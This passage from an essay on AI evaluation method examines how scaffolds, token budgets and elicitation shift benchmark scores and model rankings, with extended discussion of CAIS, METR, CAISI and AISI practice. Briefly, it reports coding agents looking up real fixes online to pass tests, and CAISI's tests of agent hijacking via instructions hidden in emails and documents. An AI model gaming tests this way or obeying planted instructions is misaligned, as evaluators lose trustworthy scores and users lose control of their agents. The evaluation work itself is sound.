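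Kapoor and colleagues built the generalist scaffold to work across many benchmarks, with general tools and prompts. They had no product to promote, yet their scaffold held back one company's models much more than another's. OpenAI's o3 scored 0% in the generalist scaffold, after using about $586 worth of tokens, and 46% in SWE-agent. The 0% is much more likely to reflect a poor fit with the scaffold than an inability to program. An evaluator who saw only the generalist results would have greatly overestimated Anthropic's lead.

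The leaderboard's OpenAI results may also be too low in general. Kapoor and colleagues list as a limitation that their agents used OpenAI's older completions API instead of the newer Responses API. All their scaffolds used the older API, so this doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI's models lost more in one scaffold than in another.

### Different scaffolds on Terminal-Bench

Different teams submit results to Terminal-Bench 2.0 for the same model in different scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives the range of results for three models on the public leaderboard.

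| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus-2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) |

Depending on which of these scores are compared, GPT-5.3-Codex is 20 points ahead of Opus 4.6 or 12 points behind. Neither comparison shows that the order depends on the scaffold, because the two models used different scaffolds in each. The teams also chose which combinations to submit and may have put more work into some than others. The scores do add to the evidence that a developer's own scaffold isn't always best for its models, since Opus 4.6 did worst in Claude Code, though GPT-5 did best in Codex.

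*When Agents Fail* (2026) avoids this problem by running every model in every scaffold. It tested models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi and Codex on all 89 tasks. DeepSeek's model had the highest average score across the scaffolds, and Alibaba's Qwen had the lowest. The best scaffold varied from model to model. MiniMax's model scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents, averaged over four attempts. But across all four models, the average scores for the two best scaffolds were only 1.3 points apart.

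Models can do best in different scaffolds and still rank in the same order. If model A scores 80 in one scaffold and 78 in another, while model B scores 60 and 62, each has a different best scaffold, but A leads by at least 16 points in both. Finding that models have different best scaffolds is therefore only weak evidence that changing the scaffold changes the ranking.

### A newer model in its developer's scaffold

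*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On 45 hard tasks, each scaffold was best for two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh model. As on Terminal-Bench, the average differences between scaffolds were small.

The study tested for a home advantage by running Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's native interface in all three scaffolds. Claude Code needs a compatibility layer to run other companies' models. If that layer had been lowering Claude Code's results, Claude Code should have beaten the other scaffolds with Opus, which doesn't need the layer. But Opus solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 tasks from a larger set, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in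 either of the others, but the lead wasn't statistically significant (the 90% intervals run from 0 to 4 points).

A home advantage of 2 points could decide a close contest but couldn't create a 10-point lead. On the larger set, the study could also rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds. This is better evidence about current coding agents than the older leaderboard results, where a poor fit between model and scaffold could lower a model's score by more than 40 points. However, the result for Opus doesn't show how many points a rival's models lose in Claude Code.

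### The same pass rate at a very different cost

A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model uses without much effect on how often it succeeds. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. On 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, changing the scaffold changed each model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks. Only the largest difference was statistically significant. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

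Why the models failed also depended on the scaffold. In Goose, both models failed mostly through faulty reasoning. In OpenHands, the main causes were poor checking or too many turns, and in OpenCode they were idle loops or lack of time. Vats and Golev attribute this pattern to the scaffolds because it was the same for both models, although two models are a small sample.

The modest differences in pass rates could become much larger under a tight token budget, because an agent that needs 40 times as many tokens may run out before it finishes.

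### Safety benchmarks

Safety tests raise the same question. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 62,808 answers from six models and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. The prompts tested whether the models avoided bias, common misconceptions and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether they refused requests when they should. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a multi-agent scaffold where a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers.

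On average, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But these are average effects, which don't determine the ranking. The next table gives the percentage of safe answers for each model except Gemini 3 Pro, whose average doesn't include the sycophancy questions.

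| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Opus leads in every column, though by only 2 points in map-reduce. The other four models scored within about 6 points of each other when they answered directly, so even small effects reordered them. Kendall's *τ* between the direct-answer ranking and the ReAct ranking is 0.8. For the multi-agent scaffold it is only about 0.1, even though that scaffold's average effect is less than one point. Most of the swaps in the multi-agent column could be chance, since the new leads are under 2 points. The swap between DeepSeek and Llama in map-reduce is much less likely to be chance, because DeepSeek led by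 3 points with direct answers and trailed by 13 in map-reduce, and each cell contains about 2,500 answers.

Map-reduce changes the task as well as the way the model works. Most questions were multiple-choice, but the copies of the model that worked on each part usually didn't see the options. When Gringras showed them the options on 200 questions, this recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models, but none for Llama. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus's score 16.8 points worse and Llama's 18.8 points better.

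The question format had a larger effect than the ReAct or multi-agent scaffold. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% with options, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% without them. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so the scoring method may explain part of the reversal. With the format fixed, running three copies of the model on the whole question and combining their answers barely changed the total scores. On multiple-choice questions, the five models gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100 both with and without this scaffold. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

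These results are weak evidence about long agent tasks. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without tools, and fewer than a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had records included a tool call. A better loop or editor can do little to help in such a test.

### When the order is likely to hold

The leaderboard results from Kapoor and colleagues mostly support Ndzomga's argument that large gaps survive a change of scaffold. In 47 of the 90 pairs of Anthropic and OpenAI entries, one entry led by at least 20 points in at least one scaffold. Only 8 of those 47 pairs changed order in the other scaffold, and in 6 of the 8 the new leader was ahead by 4 points or less. Of the 43 pairs with smaller gaps, 25 changed order.

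Gaps between the newest models are often much smaller than 20 points, so scaffold effects of a few points can change the order of adjacent models on a leaderboard. Some recent tests still show larger effects, including Starace's GAIA experiment and ARC-AGI-3, where which model came first depended on the scaffold.

The studies that test combinations of models and scaffolds probably miss some of the most important cases. Kapoor and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier and didn't test Claude Code or Codex. Vats and Golev didn't use any developer's own scaffold. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) comes closer by testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and both in Terminus-2. But its list of runs doesn't include either company's model in the other company's scaffold.

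Most of the studies are also too small to confirm a reversal between close rivals. If two models each solve about half the tasks, with one run per task and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, a 4-point lead needs about 600 tasks to be statistically significant. The largest set of agent tasks in these studies has 447, and several have 50 or fewer.

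## Ways to choose each model's setup, and what each can show

Running every model in every scaffold at every budget would cost too much, so an evaluator needs a rule for choosing a setup. Some rules fix the setup before any model runs, while others adapt it to each model. The rule affects both the cost of the test and what evaluators can conclude from a score.

### One standard scaffold

The simplest rule is to use the same scaffold, budget and type of machine for every model. CAIS does this with SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Every model works in the command-line scaffold Terminus-2, and each task gets 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and up to 100 minutes. CAIS uses a uniform setup because it wants the comparison to be fair.

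Most of the work comes before the first scored run. For example, CAIS found that agents with a command line could look up the real fix in a project's history or on GitHub, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses. Once this setup is done, adding another model should take little extra effort.

To validate the setup, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, next to the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic report.

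| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | – | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | – | 53.4 |

In Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points. Assuming, as before, one run per task and a correlation of one half, that lead is more than three standard errors. But in the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points.

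All three OpenAI models scored 4 to 15 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and CAIS reports a gap of 25 points for the older GPT-5. Anthropic's models scored about the same in Terminus-2 as Anthropic reports, or higher. This suggests that Terminus-2 favours Anthropic's models, but the table has no results for Claude in Claude Code. If Claude Code raised Opus 4.6's score by as much as Codex raised GPT-5.4's, testing both models in Terminus-2 would not change the gap between them.

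The standard scaffold also distorts comparisons within one company. GPT-5.4 beats its smallest version, nano, by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than 3 in Codex. A customer who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would overestimate how much worse the cheaper model is at coding.

### Each developer's own scaffold

Another rule is to run each model in its developer's product. Epoch AI recommends this for assessing the most that AI can currently do, but considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models.

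The evaluator has to install each product, record its version, connect it to the tasks and the token counter, and change any instructions that assume a person is present. That is more work than maintaining one scaffold, and the result is harder to reproduce because developers keep updating their products.

Even with the same product, two evaluators can get different scores. CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex and got 54.7%, 3 points below OpenAI's figure, and its score for the mini version was almost 4 points below. Only its score for nano was close to OpenAI's. The evaluators may have used different settings or versions of Codex, and CAIS's measures to stop models from looking up fixes may also have lowered its scores.

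Under this rule, the evaluator compares products, so a company can win because it has the better scaffold. The result is useful to someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex, but less useful to someone comparing the models themselves. The evaluator also needs a fallback for models whose developers don't offer a coding product.

### The best of several scaffolds

An evaluator could instead run each model in several scaffolds and report its highest score. The difficulty is that the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose three scaffolds suit model A equally well, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, about what a test of 100 tasks would give. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the three scores exceeds A's true score by an average of

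5 × 3/(2√π) ≈ 4.2 points

If an equally good rival runs in only one scaffold, A will appear 4.2 points better on average. A will get the higher score three times out of four, because each of the four scores is equally likely to be the highest and three of them are A's. A's advantage grows with the number of scaffolds it is tested in.

| Scaffolds tried for A | Average points added by luck | Chance that A beats an equal rival tried once |
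|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 67% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 83% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 91% |

Using the same tasks in every scaffold makes the errors more alike. If their correlation is one half and A has three scaffolds, luck adds 3.0 points instead of 4.2.

Giving both models the same choice of scaffolds helps too, but luck can still raise one model's score more than the other's. Suppose model B scores 20 points higher in one of the three scaffolds than in the other two. B's highest score will almost always come from that scaffold, so B gains almost nothing by chance. Model A, which does equally well in all three, still gains about 4 points by chance.

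Adjusting a scaffold by hand until the score rises, which Epoch AI calls "hill-climbing", creates the same problem. If an engineer tries ten versions of a prompt that make no real difference and reports the best result, that result was the best only by chance.

The evaluator can remove this bias by choosing a scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on a fresh set. Any luck that made a scaffold look best on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so on average it doesn't raise the final score.

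The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tries 31 public attacks on a development set, selects the most effective one against each model, and then measures how often it works on separate tasks. A real attacker would also try several methods and keep the best. Using separate tasks keeps lucky results during selection from inflating the reported success rate.

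### A scaffold chosen on practice tasks

METR uses a development set to choose scaffolds for its time-horizon measurements. The procedure has four steps:

1. METR sets up access to the model and learns how it behaves. For an open-weight model, it has to find a host that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep the private tasks.
2. It tries the model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and repairs what it calls "spurious failures".
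3. It runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks.
4. It checks the runs for cheating and for signs that the model ran out of tokens, then corrects the scores where necessary.

A model that writes correct commands in a format the scaffold can't read has clearly failed for a spurious reason. Other cases are harder to classify. When GPT-5 ended its Codex runs with offers to a user who didn't exist, one more line in the prompt might have fixed the problem. When Opus 4.5 submitted a solution it had found to be poor, the cause may have been the scaffold or the model's bad judgement. An evaluator who fixes such failures for one company's model but not for its rival's treats them unequally, even if both models have a development set.

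A checklist can make these decisions more consistent. In its checklist, the UK AI Security Institute tells researchers to establish a baseline, decide what type of analysis they will do and run a pilot study. They must also keep test data from leaking into the tuning and check whether the practice tasks differ from the scored ones. During elicitation, they should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. They should also report unsuccessful experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them.

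The institute describes elicitation as partly a craft whose methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Work that helps one company's model may therefore do little for a rival's.

The size of the development set matters as well. Suppose a model would solve 60% of tasks in one scaffold and 50% in another, and the evaluator tries each scaffold once on the same 20 practice tasks. If the two scaffolds' results on each task have a correlation of one half, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so the evaluator will pick the worse scaffold almost one time in five. Scoring the chosen scaffold on fresh tasks keeps selection from inflating the score, but it can't correct a bad choice.

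A larger development set leaves fewer tasks for the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets, with two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

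On a benchmark of 100 tasks, this would leave 20 to 30 for the final score, and a result near 50% would have a standard error of 9 to 11 points, compared with 5 if all 100 were used. The network stresses that these percentages are only a starting point and that the number of tasks in each set matters more. METR instead uses a small development set and a much larger test set, which makes scores more precise but increases the risk of choosing the wrong scaffold.

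METR's procedure typically takes at least one to two weeks per model. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but infrastructure failures and broken tasks often force restarts. METR has limited capacity and does not promise to cover every notable model. After an update in May 2026, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

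### Equal engineering time

An evaluator could also put the same amount of engineering work into each model's setup, but this is more an ideal than an established practice. In METR's 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues reused existing scaffolds for most models. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest.

To give each model equal engineering time, the evaluator would set a number of hours, record every change, freeze each scaffold at the deadline and score the models on fresh tasks. The engineers would also have to alternate between models, because what they learn from the first one could help them with the second. At two and a half engineer-weeks per model, testing 12 models would take 30 engineer-weeks.

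Spending equal time on each model doesn't ensure equal elicitation. Suppose a week of work on each of two models raises both scores by 10 points, when the most they could rise is 12 points for the first and 25 for the second. The first model is then 2 points below its best score and the second is 15 points below. After METR had spent six days with o1-preview, many of the model's failures still looked fixable.

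The evaluator can check for this problem by testing each scaffold on the development set every day and publishing the results. If one model's score has levelled off by the deadline and the other's is still rising, the rising score is probably further below what its model can do.

### Several scores instead of one

Evaluators can report more than one result. ARC Prize publishes scores from two scaffolds, and AISI publishes curves over a range of token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a function of computing resources and using the same range of budgets when comparing model generations.

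A curve over budgets requires only one set of long runs per model, but each additional scaffold requires a new set. Testing eight models in three scaffolds takes 24 sets instead of eight. At about 1,000 runs per set, as METR uses, that would be 24,000 runs.

Publishing several scores shows readers how much the setup matters, but it also lets a company advertise whichever result suits it. Readers may mistakenly compare scores from different scaffolds, as many did with GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator can also influence the results by choosing which scaffolds to publish. Committing to a list of scaffolds before running any model reduces that risk.

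### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, CAISI published a draft guide, *NIST AI 800-2*, and invited comments until the end of March. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards in the United States. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary.

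The international network builds on this draft, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The network takes three principles of test design from the draft: comparability between models, external validity (conditions close to those of real use) and cost control. These can conflict, because a standard scaffold is cheap and makes scores comparable but may not resemble how anyone uses the models.

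The network partly resolves the conflict by separating how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator grades them. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers the same way. But how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on the purpose of the test, because testing a model with a prompt that doesn't suit it reveals little about what it could do with a better one. Evaluators should also record each change to the setup, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

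Both CAIS's procedure and METR's can satisfy this advice. However, the network's guide mainly covers question-and-answer tests. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but for scaffold design it refers evaluators to *NIST AI 800-2*, METR's example protocol and other work.

In separate advice about cheating, NIST recommends standardising what agents may use and do on each benchmark. Evaluators can do that without giving every model the same scaffold. For example, they could let each model use its own editor while forbidding all of them to look up the answers online.

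The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for companies that develop AI models. According to the network, Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Elicitation affects all three. If a model fails only because the scaffold can't read its tool calls, the test lacks internal validity as a measure of ability. If an attacker would use a much better scaffold, the test has less external validity. An adapted scaffold can fix both problems, but others can reproduce the result only if the evaluator documents the changes.

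### How CAISI compares Chinese and American models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models against American ones, using a setup that is partly standard and partly adapted to each model. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it kept the scaffold and token budgets the same across models and chose its benchmarks in advance (CAISI, 2026). All the models ran in Inspect's ReAct loop on agent tasks.

CAISI ran the open-weight V4 Pro on its own servers, with the settings DeepSeek recommends for context length, temperature, system prompt and retained reasoning. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that the model was working properly.

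The token budgets use a weighted count:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

CAISI allows 500,000 weighted tokens per attempt on SWE-bench Verified. An agent would use 346,000 of them if it wrote 100,000 tokens and read 200,000 different ones, rereading them often enough to bring its total input to 10 million. CAISI says its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

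In its later test of GLM-5.2, CAISI adapted one prompt to the model. For mathematics problems, it used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. CAISI's mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those it had published before GLM-5.2 came out, so it probably used the prompt only for GLM-5.2.

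That choice could affect the ranking. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% to 98.6% on the three mathematics tests, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. A loss of 5–10% would have put it clearly behind. The prompt gives a better idea of what GLM-5.2 can do, but it means the models did not receive identical inputs.

### Could the setup explain DeepSeek's lag?

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, as percentages.

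| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |

The first three are agent tests, so an unsuitable scaffold could have lowered V4 Pro's scores on them. But V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, for which CAISI doesn't report using an agent scaffold, so the scaffold probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

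CAISI combines its results into one scale, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. CAISI considers V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which came out about eight months before GPT-5.5. The American lead therefore grew by roughly 460 points in eight months, or 58 points a month.

If CAISI's setup lowered V4 Pro's success rate on typical tasks from 65% to 50% without affecting the American models, V4 Pro would lose about 107 points and its lag would look almost two months longer. To turn a two-month lag into an eight-month one, the setup would have to lower V4 Pro's score by about 345 points, equivalent to a drop in its success rate from 88% to 50%. This calculation is rough because progress isn't perfectly steady, but an error that large on every benchmark seems unlikely. The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. V4 Pro was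 roughly level with the American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but behind on several others.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for recent open-weight models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on The Last Ones it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI says its setup probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because AISI did no elicitation specifically for them.

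If so, defenders have less time to prepare than estimated. The token limit doesn't seem to have distorted the result on the short tasks, since the same closed models were the closest match when AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. But AISI can't measure how much the lack of elicitation matters without trying to improve the open-weight models' setups.

### When one model is more capable than another

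A test with a standard scaffold can show that model A solves more of a particular set of tasks than model B when both use that scaffold. To claim that A is more capable in general, an evaluator needs evidence that A also leads when each model has a setup that suits it.

CAIS's results don't provide that evidence for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Opus leads by 6.2 points when both use Terminus-2. If GPT-5.4 runs in Codex instead, the lead falls to 2 points, or about one standard error, and running Opus in Claude Code might change it again. The results support the claim that Opus scores higher when both models use Terminus-2, but not a claim about which model programs better in its best setup.

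Testing each model in a scaffold chosen on practice tasks supports a broader claim, especially if the evaluator also tries the developers' scaffolds and the models' ranking stays the same. Evaluators need to do less of this testing when the lead is larger. Most of the scaffold effects they have measured on recent coding tests would be too small to erase GPT-5.5's 34-point lead over V4 Pro on PortBench.

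### When a model is below a danger threshold

A score is only a lower bound on a model's capability. Any of these procedures can therefore show that a model has passed a danger threshold, but showing that it is below one requires ruling out that a better setup would take it past the threshold.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. If the tasks are independent, zero successes in 41 imply a success rate below about 7%, with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to the setup AISI and CAISI used, and the way Moonshot AI hosted the model restricted which tests they could run.

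A convincing claim of safety would need much more elicitation. The evaluator would have to choose the scaffold using practice tasks, try the developer's own as well, increase the token budget until the score stopped rising, and document failed attempts to raise it further. The score should also be well below the threshold, because more elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by 29 points.

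The model's safeguards also have to be off, since a refusal can look like a lack of ability. In its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests, but left in place any refusals trained into the models. An attacker can remove such refusals from an open-weight model, so a test that leaves them in could miss a dangerous ability.

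For this claim, a shared scaffold that suits A but not B could make B appear safe when it isn't. A fair regulator should therefore require equally good evidence that each model is below the threshold, even if that means treating them differently by doing more elicitation for B.

### When the claim is about a particular attacker

To estimate what a particular attacker could do with a model, the evaluator should match the attacker's skill, tools and money. For a lone amateur, the evaluator might use an off-the-shelf product with its normal safeguards and a small budget. For a well-funded group, the evaluator might use a custom scaffold and a large budget, and remove the refusals from open-weight models. McFadyen and colleagues note that high-budget results are informative about well-resourced attackers, while low-budget results show how accessible an ability is to others.

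Equal token budgets don't represent attackers with equal money. AISI calculates that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if some got further than others, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

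Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from less than 1% to more than 40%. Even a more precise estimate would apply only to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered, because the simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms.
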